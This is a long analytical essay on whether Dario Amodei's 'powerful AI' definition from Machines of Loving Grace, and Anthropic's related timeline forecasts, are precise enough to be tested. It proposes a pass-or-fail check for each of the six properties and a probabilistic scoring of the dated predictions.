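# Is "powerful AI" in Amodei's Machines of Loving Grace too loosely defined to test?

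## What Amodei claimed, and what critics say is wrong with it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, uses the term "powerful AI" for a future AI system more able than the best human experts at most intellectual work. He set out the term in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on what a good future with AI might look like. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it could also take much longer. Anthropic has since repeated the forecast, with changes. 2026 is now ending, and some critics doubt that the wording is clear enough to tell whether the forecast came true.

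### The six properties

Amodei has in mind one AI model, or several working together, probably similar in form to the large language models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. It has six properties:

1. Intelligence. The model is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Amodei's examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch.
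2. Interfaces. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can direct people, order materials or guide experiments, and it does so with more skill than "the most capable humans in the world".
3. Autonomy. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them alone, asking for clarification as a smart employee would.
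4. No body, but control of tools. It lives on computers, yet it can operate laboratory equipment, robots and other machines through them.
5. Number and speed. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software.
6. Independent or joint work. The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups of them tuned for particular jobs.

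Amodei's summary of the whole list is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei tries to make his terms precise in two of the essay's footnotes. In one, he rejects AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as people at most mental work) as "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". These two terms may not mean the same thing, since an AI could reach expert level in science without surpassing Nobel laureates. In the other footnote, he defines "intelligence" as a general problem-solving capability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He grants that researchers disagree about whether this is one ability or a collection of separate ones, and leaves the debate "for another time". Leaving it unsettled makes his definition harder to test. If the abilities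 are separate, a model could be far better than a laureate at finding proofs but far worse at choosing which problem deserves a year's work, and "smarter than" doesn't specify how to combine the two.

The gap matters little within the essay, where Amodei wanted to describe the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, in health, neuroscience, poverty, government and work. He needed a starting point, "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting", so he stipulated one, conceded that "there is room for disagreement" about it, and set aside the question of timing. Because his argument supposes that powerful AI already exists, it can tolerate an imprecise threshold. The case for faster progress in biology is the same whether the clock starts in spring or autumn. A forecast needs a much more precise threshold, because somebody has to decide by a given day whether powerful AI exists.

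### How the wording changed

In March 2025 Anthropic submitted advice on a national AI plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In it, Anthropic (2025) listed four properties of powerful AI instead of six, and reworded the ones it kept. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay about AI's dangers. He proposed to start "by being precise about what level of AI we are talking about", and repeated the 2024 definition almost word for word. Some paragraphs later he asked readers to imagine a literal country of geniuses with 50 million inhabitants.

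| | Amodei, October 2024 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Amodei, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | "smarter than" a Nobel winner in most relevant fields | "matching or exceeding" Nobel winners in most disciplines | definition as in 2024; the imagined geniuses are "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner" |
| Skill with interfaces | above the most capable humans | able to use all of them; no level of skill given | as in 2024 |
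| Copies | millions | absent from the list | definition as in 2024; 50 million in the imagined country |
| Speed | roughly 10 to 100 times human | absent from the list | definition as in 2024; "hundreds of times faster" and ten actions to one in the imagined country |

The 2025 version sets a lower threshold. A model that equalled Nobel laureates without surpassing them would meet Anthropic's definition but not Amodei's. The difference over interfaces is larger still. Anthropic requires only that a model be able to "navigate" them all, which a fairly clumsy model with access could do, whereas Amodei required more skill than any person has. Anthropic also leaves writing out of its named fields and drops Amodei's example of writing extremely good novels. The omission may not matter, since Anthropic introduced its list with "including", but in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh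 Patel, Amodei put writing a novel among the tasks he was least sure AI would master, because such work is hard to verify.

The omission of the copies is stranger, because Anthropic kept the slogan "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which implies many of them. The documents offer too little evidence for even a best guess at the reason, but shortening the list for busy officials is at least as plausible as a deliberate retreat. Anthropic also used the softer wording elsewhere. Its web post about the submission lists the same four properties, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that the coming systems would "match or exceed Nobel Prize winners", in an answer that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

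Amodei repeated the original definition in 2026, which restored the stricter threshold and is good evidence that he means that one. The figure of 50 million is an illustration. It follows the words "Imagine, say", Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, and Fortune (2026) reasonably called the country of geniuses a metaphor. The forecast would therefore not be wrong just because only 20 million copies were running. Even so, the analogy falls short of the promised precision. In a single sentence, Amodei gives two different speeds for AI, hundreds of times faster than people and ten cognitive actions for each of theirs.

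None of these rewordings makes the threshold clearer. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei referred to "what I've called Powerful AI" and explained it with the slogan. Anyone judging the forecast would do best to use the 2024 text, and to note if the forecast passes only under the easier 2025 wording.

### What the critics object to

Critics complain that the threshold for "powerful AI" is vague, that Amodei's date and confidence are loosely stated, and that nobody is assigned to judge whether the threshold has been met. Few critics make all three complaints.

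*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the most careful treatment of the threshold. Greenblatt finds that Anthropic's descriptions "don't fully clarify key aspects of this level of capability". First, "powerful AI" may cover a range of ability, with the forecast concerning the bottom of the range and Amodei's six properties describing the middle or the top. Second, a task of "weeks" may be one that would take a person weeks, or one that the AI itself works on for weeks. These readings differ greatly, because at 50 times human speed a week of the AI's time is nearly a year of a person's. Third, it is unclear whether "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" includes the variety of minds inside a large company. If it does not, the AI could replace any single employee but would still need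 a good deal of human help to replace the whole firm. Greenblatt assumes that the variety is included, because the narrower reading fits poorly with Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses".

An earlier forecast was also loose enough for Amodei and Patel to understand it differently. In 2023 Amodei told Patel to expect, within about three years, AI systems that would be hard to tell from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel granted in 2026 that this had come true, but said "spiritually I feel unsatisfied" because he had pictured a system that could also automate large parts of white-collar work.

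Greenblatt observes that some of Anthropic's statements about when powerful AI will arrive sound like better than even odds, and others like no more than a substantial chance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, more harshly describes forecasts of AGI as "optimistic dates largely pulled out of hats", though his example is an earlier interview with Amodei, not the 2024 essay. Marcus is objecting to the lack of evidence, but a date with little evidence behind it can still be exact enough to prove wrong. The word "could" is a bigger obstacle to testing, because the claim that powerful AI could arrive by a certain date isn't refuted if it arrives later.

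Critics have commented less on the fact that Amodei named no panel, examination or benchmark to decide whether powerful AI has arrived. Greenblatt comes closest to objecting when he warns that judging from public evidence could be slow if companies keep their strongest models in-house, although he expects their own employees to find it fairly easy to tell whether AI has taken over AI research. Amodei came nearest to an answer in the interview with Patel, when he said that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. That test works for a system far beyond the threshold, but it is not much help with one that has only just crossed it or that runs only on a company's internal network.

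Greenblatt thinks Anthropic deserves some credit for making predictions at all, but he wishes they "were more precise, better operationalized", meaning stated in terms of things people can observe and check.

### Vague and unfalsifiable

That wish is quite different from a charge that the forecast can never fail. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. A term is vague if it clearly applies in some cases, clearly doesn't in others, and is unclear in between. A prediction that uses a vague term can still be falsifiable. "Heap" is a standard example of a vague word, since no one can say how many flakes it takes, but a bare doorstep would still refute the prediction that there will be a heap of snow on it tomorrow. People would argue about the result only in a borderline case, such as a thin drift in the corner. It is also possible for a precise prediction to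 be unfalsifiable. "Some day a machine will score full marks on this exam" is quite precise, but it can never be contradicted by waiting because it sets no deadline.

Like the word "heap", Amodei's definition has clear negative cases. He pointed to one himself in February 2026, when he said of the country of geniuses, "We don't have that now. That is very clear." The definition requires all six properties, so clearly lacking one is enough to rule a model out. This makes it much easier to conclude "not yet" than "yes". Greenblatt, for example, described a state of the world in mid-2027 that would clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction.

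Some cases are still unclear. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, yet he still placed powerful AI at least a year or so away. Proving unsolved theorems is his first example of what a powerful AI can do, so a model can evidently start to do one of the sample feats without qualifying. He also has not said how many fields count as "most". A forecaster could make the forecast impossible to disprove by treating each disappointing result as a borderline case, or by switching to an easier wording when the strict one failed. That would be a fault in the forecaster's scoring, which the 2024 definition doesn't require.

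No prominent critic appears to have called the definition itself unfalsifiable. In a news column that Doug Belshaw quoted on his blog, the industry's "favorite unfalsifiable claims" include Amodei's remark about a future in which "cancer is cured" and the economy grows at 10% a year. Kate Aronoff, in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, from June 2026, objects to "an ill-defined set of benefits". Both complaints are about what powerful AI would bring, not whether anyone could recognise it. Marcus treats the forecast as one that can fail. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* he sets it beside Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about replacing radiologists and Elon Musk's about robotaxis, both of which he counts as misses. He also writes that Amodei "promised" such an AI, which overstates what Amodei said.

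### Were the rivals any clearer?

A defender of Amodei can reply that in 2024 his definition was more specific than those of rival laboratories. This holds for OpenAI, whose 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition includes nothing about speed, copies or task length, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones.

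The reply is only half right when applied to Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues there, ranks systems by how they compare with skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Amodei says more about copies and speed, but the paper defines ability more exactly. Given an agreed list of tasks, which the paper does not supply, a tester could estimate a system's percentile among skilled adults. Amodei's standard of "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is harder to apply to mathematics, programming or engineering, which have no Nobel Prize.

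Anthropic went further than its rivals by giving a date for powerful AI. When Greenblatt wrote, he knew of no other AI company with an official timeline for AGI, although OpenAI had just announced an internal goal of automating AI research by March 2028. But a longer definition is not necessarily easier to test. A large enough survey of jobs might show whether an AI meets OpenAI's one-line definition, while testing Amodei's requires six separate judgments. The hardest, on intelligence, depends on a debate that he chose to leave for another time.

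## Turning the six properties into checks

To check Amodei's definition, a judge needs to know what would count as a pass or a failure for each property. The table lists proposed criteria for both, based on the 2024 text, and gives a verdict for early December 2026. "Undecidable as worded" means two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the verdict. "Unknown" means the wording is clear enough but the facts are private.

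| Property | Pass | Failure | Words that block a verdict | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | AI outdoes prize-winning specialists on their own subjects in more than half of an agreed list of fields | Specialists still do better in half the fields or more | "a Nobel Prize winner", "most", "relevant" | Undecidable as worded; not shown on the strict reading |
| Interfaces | AI beats the world's best people at every remote task | Somebody is better at one of them | "all of these tasks" blocks a pass, but not a failure | Access: met. Skill: almost certainly not met |
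| Autonomy | AI usually finishes week-long tasks, asking only for clarification | It usually needs rescuing | "take", "or", "as necessary" | Hours: met. Weeks: undecidable as worded |
| Control of tools | AI operates a laboratory instrument or robot remotely | It cannot | None, because "can" sets no level of skill | Met |
| Number and speed | The training computers could run at least two million copies, each at 10 times human speed or more | Too few copies, or too slow | "absorb information" | Speed: met, probably since 2024. Number: unknown |
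| Independent or joint work | Copies do unrelated jobs, and large groups of them work together as well as a human organisation | Groups do worse than people would | "in the same way humans would" | Independent: met. Joint: undecidable as worded |

### Which laureate, and which fields?

"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" could mean comparing the AI with the same laureate in every field. Any good chatbot would probably beat a chemistry laureate in most of them, since a career in chemistry doesn't teach contract law or programming. The phrase could also mean comparing the AI with a different laureate in each field, always on the laureate's own subject. That test is much harder, and it is the one that fits a "country of geniuses". Elsewhere in the definition, Amodei requires more skill than "the most capable humans in the world", which also suggests the harder test.

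Even the harder contest needs rules, because Nobel committees reward discoveries, which can depend a good deal on persistence or luck, while Amodei wrote of "pure intelligence". Laureates also differ from one another, and mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so it would need a substitute such as the Fields Medal. A reasonable check would give the AI and a typical prizewinner the same open problems and let other specialists judge the results.

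"Most" presumably means more than half, but the total is unclear because Amodei names five fields and then adds "etc." He also doesn't explain what the fields have to be relevant to. The best guess is the progress that the essay goes on to predict, which begins with biology and health. On that reading, biology has to stay on the list even if AI performs poorly at it.

### The theorem example

Amodei says this general standard means the AI can perform three concrete feats. The easiest to judge is proving unsolved theorems, which AI has now done for some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

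On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, gives the tightest possible control on the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted it.

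Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ operations, so its exponent is 3. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, later work lowered it to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In October, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25. Outside mathematicians re-proved the result, and Shpilka (2026) explained it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper adds an argument that no method can have a lower exponent, and OpenAI reports that it has formalised the value of the exponent in Lean. The argument assumes that a faster algorithm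 exists and uses it to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated shrinking would make the networks smaller than a minimum size that OpenAI had proved separately, so the faster algorithm cannot exist.

AI therefore clearly meets the theorem example. Sceptics could once ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), argues that this objection no longer works because the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance.

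An AI that performs particular feats doesn't necessarily meet the general standard. Amodei infers the feats from general ability, reasoning that an AI smarter than Nobel laureates could prove theorems. But an AI could prove theorems without having that general ability. Similarly, a person who was brilliant at everything would presumably play superb chess, but chess programs beat every human player for decades without being brilliant at anything else.

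Mathematics is also unusual in that computers can check its proofs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two checking programs passed the proof without errors. Yet his 265-page draft guide to the proof still rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. Mathematicians knew that the proof was right before they could explain it to one another. An AI system can try a huge number of ideas when a machine will reliably reject the bad ones, but no machine can do that for a biologist's theory of ageing or a novelist's second chapter. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Even if he is right, that leaves open how well AI does at work that nobody can definitely test.

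The credit is also shared, since Alpöge writes that he chose the two ideas to combine and "guided us to the right situation", after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So the proof is strong evidence that Claude can outdo a professional mathematician at technical argument, but weaker evidence that it can choose an approach. This doubt applies less to OpenAI's result, because Maier describes it as machine-generated. On balance, AI probably now surpasses a typical Fields medallist at proving things, but it is much less clear whether it surpasses one at deciding what is worth proving.

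### Codebases, biology and novels

Another of Amodei's three feats is to "write difficult codebases from scratch". The Riemann proof is a codebase of 175,187 files, all of which compiled when Rubinstein tried them. But size is a poor measure of difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, so well over 99% of the original was unnecessary. A proof also has no users and doesn't need to run quickly.

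Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, suggested a better check, which is to have an AI rewrite the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch in C. The new compiler would have to compile programs about as fast as the original, and the compiled programs would have to run about as fast. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a machine, so testers can compare the copy with the original on thousands of programs. This check would settle whether AI meets the example, but not whether it meets the general standard for programming. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, told an International Monetary Fund audience in October 2026 that AI was more capable than "the vast majority of the world's software engineers". In the same speech, which Clark (2026) published in *Import AI 477*, he declared that the singularity had begun. Even with so little caution, he did not claim that AI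 had passed the best engineers.

Amodei set a high standard for biology. He described a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments and invents new methods, rather than just a tool for analysing data. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. An AI would clearly pass in biology if it made a discovery of that kind and other laboratories adopted it.

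The most prominent candidate from 2026 is an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 AI agents searched a large DNA database. The company's experts do not know what the system does. Claude has noticed something odd in the data, as biologists did at the start of CRISPR's history, and Amodei's account of CRISPR suggests how much may remain to be done. He writes that biologists had known about the natural system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.

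Anthropic's claim to the credit is also in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a University of Copenhagen expert, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. If he is right, the finding is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Even if Anthropic's account is correct in every detail, discovering an enzyme system of unknown function is still some way short of a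 Nobel laureate's work.

Clark's other examples from biology are viruses that researchers used AI to design from scratch and largely AI-designed drugs in clinical trials. These are serious achievements, but they fall short of the virtual biologist because they show AI contributing to research that people direct.

A fair check for "extremely good novels" would have experienced readers judge AI novels and prize-shortlisted human ones without knowing which were which. There is little evidence on AI writing of that length. Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and is quick to praise new models, said of their writing in late November 2026 that "AIs remain remarkably bad at it". This suggests AI would currently fail the check, but it is one commentator's opinion about writing in general, and a good blind trial would outweigh it.

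A judge who used the harder contest might then give AI a pass in mathematics and a generous pass in programming, and mark biology and writing as not shown and engineering as untested. That is two fields out of five, which isn't "most". But a defender of the forecast could drop writing, arguing that Amodei's other name for powerful AI is "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", and count engineering as part of programming. AI would then pass with two fields out of three, without having improved. The text gives little support for this, since Amodei lists writing and engineering separately, but "relevant" is loose enough for someone to try it.

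### Interfaces, autonomy and tools

Leading models can already read, listen, type, click and browse, so checking for access to these interfaces does little to distinguish powerful AI from current models. But Amodei also requires the AI to beat the most capable humans at "all of these tasks", which include watching and making videos. A tester would therefore have to compare the AI with the best person in the world at each task. Beating ordinary volunteers on a test of computer use, even by a wide margin, would not be enough.

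A tester can show a failure with one task that some person does better. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, an early-2026 journal notice of Amodei's second essay, suggested using his properties as a checklist and rated the use of digital tools "well in progress", which is short of superhuman. Programming is probably the remote work that AI does best, and even there Clark claimed only "the vast majority". Remote work also includes written communication, and if Mowshowitz is even roughly right about AI's writing, AI fails the skill clause on that alone.

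Amodei's wording on autonomy is much looser. Greenblatt is unsure whether "hours, days, or weeks" refers to a person's working time or the AI's running time, and depending on the answer, a judge could classify the same project as taking "hours" or far longer than "weeks". For example, the agents in Anthropic's enzyme search ran for 21 hours. Multiplied by 950 agents, that is nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

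The phrase "hours, days, or weeks" is also ambiguous, because an AI that could handle tasks of a few hours but never of a week would arguably satisfy it. Amodei doesn't say how often the AI must succeed, either. He allows it to ask for clarification "as necessary", but Alpöge did far more than clarify during the weeks he spent on the Riemann proof, so that project can't show that Claude works alone for weeks.

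The clause on tools, by contrast, is almost too easy to satisfy. It requires that the model "can control" existing equipment through a computer, without specifying how well. Clark reports that AI systems are increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment remotely without human help, which is enough to pass. A stricter check, which Amodei's definition doesn't require, would give an AI an unfamiliar laboratory and test whether it could complete a standard experiment there.

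### Speed and number of copies

The models of 2024 already met the speed requirement when Amodei wrote it. In a footnote he explains that 10 to 100 times human speed "is roughly the current speed of AI systems", since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A critic can object that the model must also "absorb information" this fast, and that reading a page isn't the same as learning from it. The journal notice similarly counts speed as achieved in some domains but lists real-time learning as an exception. But Amodei measures only reading and writing in his footnote, which is the better guide to what he meant.

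The number of copies is a question of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about two operations per active parameter (the adjustable numbers it uses at each step) to produce one token, a fragment of a word. So:

copies ≈ (operations per second the cluster achieves) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second for each copy)

In an example with round, invented numbers, a cluster that achieves 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, running a model with a trillion active parameters at 50 tokens per second, could support three million copies, which passes the check. If the model were five times larger and the cluster achieved only a third as many operations per second, the number would fall to 200,000, which fails. Companies generally don't publish the figures needed to tell which case is closer to the truth for their best models, so outsiders can't give a firm verdict, though the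 companies' own engineers probably could in an afternoon.

Amodei requires only that the training computers could run millions of copies, not that anyone does run them. He notes that this figure "matches projected cluster sizes by ~2027", but his earliest date for powerful AI is 2026. By his own projection, an AI that arrived then might have every other property but not enough computers.

Copies of a model routinely work on unrelated tasks, because each user's conversation with a chatbot is separate. Whether copies can work together "in the same way humans would collaborate" is harder to judge. The 950 agents in the enzyme search divided up a large job, but a database search splits easily into parts. A harder check would be a project in which the copies had to argue over a plan, notice one another's mistakes and change course.

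### All six at once

Requiring all six properties together is stricter than it may appear. If each property had a 90% chance of being in place by some date, and the chances were independent, the chance of having all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The properties tend to improve together, so the actual figure would be higher, but someone who is nearly certain about each one should still be less certain about all six.

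A claim that powerful AI exists today would therefore be easy to refute, because the skill clause on interfaces is almost certainly not met. But that clause could remain unmet for a very long time. A stubborn sceptic could deny that powerful AI existed as long as one film director made better videos than any machine, even if AI had taken over most of science.

So a critic can fairly object that the definition lets people raise or lower the threshold. A sceptic could point to the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026 and to novels afterwards, while an enthusiast can treat the theorem example as if it were the whole definition. Readers also disagree about roughly how high the threshold is. Arena Magazine's *life liberty and superintelligence* remarks that others might call Amodei's powerful AI either "artificial general intelligence" or "artificial superintelligence", which many people think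 are very different things.

The best reply is that a term can depend on a cluster of properties and still, like "heap", be vague only near its threshold. "City" depends on population, density, government and services, yet Tokyo is clearly a city and a hamlet clearly isn't. Similarly, the chatbots of 2024 clearly did not qualify as powerful AI, and a system that outperformed the best specialists in every laboratory clearly would. In early 2026 the journal notice rated Amodei's properties one by one, without apparent difficulty, and judged intelligence, autonomy and the coordination of copies to be "significant obstacles".

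The reply helps less at the end of 2026, because in mathematics AI has moved from clearly below the threshold to somewhere near or above it, while other fields lag behind. A judge can limit the room for argument by deciding in advance which failures matter. Amodei wanted the definition to mark the start of five to ten years of very fast progress, so a sensible rule is that a shortfall should count if it would hold that progress up. Being unable to take a question in biology through to a confirmed and useful result would count, but making worse videos than a film director would not. The enzyme search stopped well short of such a result.

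## Fixing the date and the confidence

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as powerful AI, anyone testing the prediction would still need to know when Amodei expected it and how sure he was. He and Anthropic have given several answers since 2024. In the table, "no date" marks a statement that can't be proved wrong just by time passing.

| When and where | Statement | What would prove it wrong |
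|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | It "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | No date |
| January 2025, Davos interview | Two to three years, plausibly longer | No firm date, though a long delay after January 2028 would count against it |
| February 2025, statement on the Paris AI summit | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030" | First part: no date. Second part: its absence at the end of 2030 |
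| March 2025, Anthropic's web post | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Its absence in about mid-2027 |
| March 2025, Anthropic's submission to OSTP | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and "will be built during this Administration" | First part: no date. Second part: its absence on 20 January 2029 |
| March 2025, think-tank talk | Two, three or "maybe four years", with "70 or 80 percent" confidence | Its absence in March 2029 |
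| January 2026, essay | A "decent chance" within 1–2 years and a "very strong chance" within a few | First part: no date. Second part: its absence in about 2029 or 2030, depending on "few" |
| February 2026, interview with Patel | It "could" come in one to two years; 90% likely within ten | First part: no date. Second part: its absence in February 2036 |
| June 2026, essay | Likely if scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" | The laws hold until mid-2028 and it still doesn't exist |

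Amodei is cautious about the near end of his range and much firmer about the far end. The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) reports that he said "I don't know if it'll be 2027" in the Davos interview, but did not expect the wait to be much longer. In a discussion with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, transcribed by the newsletter A Letter a Day, he found it "very hard" to see how progress could take longer than a few years. The far dates are easier to test than the near ones, which get most of the attention.

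The 2024 essay also implies a less noticed date for the arrival of powerful AI. Amodei imagined the world achieving his whole list of medical advances "7-12 years from now", which he described as in line with an aggressive AI timeline. He allowed 5 to 10 years for those advances once powerful AI existed. The two-year difference means his aggressive case had powerful AI arriving in about October 2026.

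### Anthropic's two versions

In March 2025 Anthropic made two different forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. In its web post, it wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written nothing so definite. In the formal submission, it wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt called the mismatch strange.

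The submission's one firm claim is that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". Greenblatt takes this to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029, and points out that someone could believe that and still give early 2027 only a 25% chance.

Amodei's talk that month at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, supports the weaker reading. In the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says he expects models as intelligent as Nobel laureates in two, three or maybe four years, with 70 or 80% confidence. The earliest of those dates was March 2027. If he thought there was about a 75% chance of such models by March 2029, he probably put the chance of having them by early 2027 well under 50%. So the submission is probably closer to his real view than the post.

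Clark also told Politico that week that powerful AI systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027, so the post was not just a slip. In that answer, which Willison reproduced, Clark did introduce the idea as "this notion". The news site Semafor then reported that Amodei "expects" powerful AI to reach consumers as early as the following year, although Anthropic had predicted only that somebody would build it.

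### "Could", "expect" and the moving window

A claim that powerful AI could arrive by a given date may still be true if the date passes without it, just as a die that could have landed on six may land on two. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that there was never a realistic chance, and a single missed date can't show that.

"We expect" is different, because people normally use it for something they think more likely than not. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in the stated period, the forecast in Anthropic's post will have been wrong. That wouldn't make it unreasonable, but Anthropic ought to record the miss. Greenblatt takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, or the first half on a charitable reading, so the forecast is still open in December 2026.

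The June 2026 version adds a condition about scaling laws, the observed pattern in which AI improves predictably as developers add computing power and training. Amodei wrote that if they continue for another year or two, "we are likely to get" powerful AI. If the laws broke down in 2027, the forecast would no longer apply, so a lack of powerful AI would not make it wrong.

Amodei also tends to give a length of time instead of a date, so the window moves forward whenever he repeats it, and the forecast can't be shown wrong if readers forget the earlier versions. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", and added that he had said so in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In that essay he had named a year, 2026. The two were nearly equivalent in October 2024, but by January 2026 "1–2 years" meant some time between January 2027 and January 2028. By June "a year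 or two" extended to the middle of 2028.

Amodei's record is better than that. Two to three years from January 2025 is the same period as one to two years from January 2026, so his window did not move during that year. Its earliest date slipped by about eight months between October 2024 and June 2026, measured from the October 2026 date implied by his first essay. Meanwhile, his wording strengthened from "could" to "likely". In footnotes to the January 2026 essay, he explained that he had grown more confident over time and cited an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability.

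The simplest remedy is to record the deadline for each forecast and not let a later forecast replace it. Amodei's margin of error makes this more necessary. He told Patel in February 2026 that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". In the same interview, as Fortune (2026) reported, he said a country of geniuses could exist in one to two years. Because the margin is as wide as the window, almost any result before 2030 could pass for roughly what he expected.

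### How much one miss can settle

Amodei's defenders can fairly reply that his hedges are honest, since nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. A forecaster who named a single month without qualification would be easier to test but less truthful. A hedged forecast becomes testable once it carries a probability, because a judge can then compare that probability with another forecaster's.

Anthropic's written statements give no probability for the early date. Greenblatt supposes that the company meant about 50% by early 2027. His own estimate, based mainly on past trends in AI ability, was about 6%. To compare the two forecasts, a judge divides the probability one side gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other side gave to it.

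| If Anthropic meant | A miss favours the sceptic by | A hit favours Anthropic by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 ÷ 0.50, about 1.9 to 1 | 0.50 ÷ 0.06, about 8.3 to 1 |
| 25% | 0.94 ÷ 0.75, about 1.25 to 1 | 0.25 ÷ 0.06, about 4.2 to 1 |

Suppose a reader starts out thinking Anthropic and the sceptic are equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. After a miss, the reader should be about 65% confident in the sceptic if Anthropic meant 50%, but only 56% if it meant 25%. After a hit, the reader should be 89% confident in Anthropic if it meant 50%, and 81% if it meant 25%. A hit would change the reader's confidence more because the sceptic thought it very unlikely, whereas both sides thought a miss quite possible.

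One miss is therefore only weak evidence. At 1.9 to 1, it would take four independent misses to reach odds of more than 10 to 1 against Anthropic, and at 1.25 to 1 it would take eleven. Restating the same forecast every few months doesn't produce independent tests, since one slow year would make all the versions miss. Greenblatt accepts that people shouldn't change their minds too much over this forecast alone, but thinks it very important that its proponents admit a miss if one occurs.

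People would learn far more from the later deadline, but they would have to wait until the end of 2030. In the Paris statement, which Anthropic published, Amodei was "almost certain" of a country of geniuses by 2030. If "almost certain" means a probability of 95%, and a sceptic puts it at 40%, a miss would favour the sceptic by 12 to 1 (0.60 ÷ 0.05).

### The forecast about code

Even a forecast with a number and a deadline doesn't always get a clear verdict. At the CFR event in March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. He said AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

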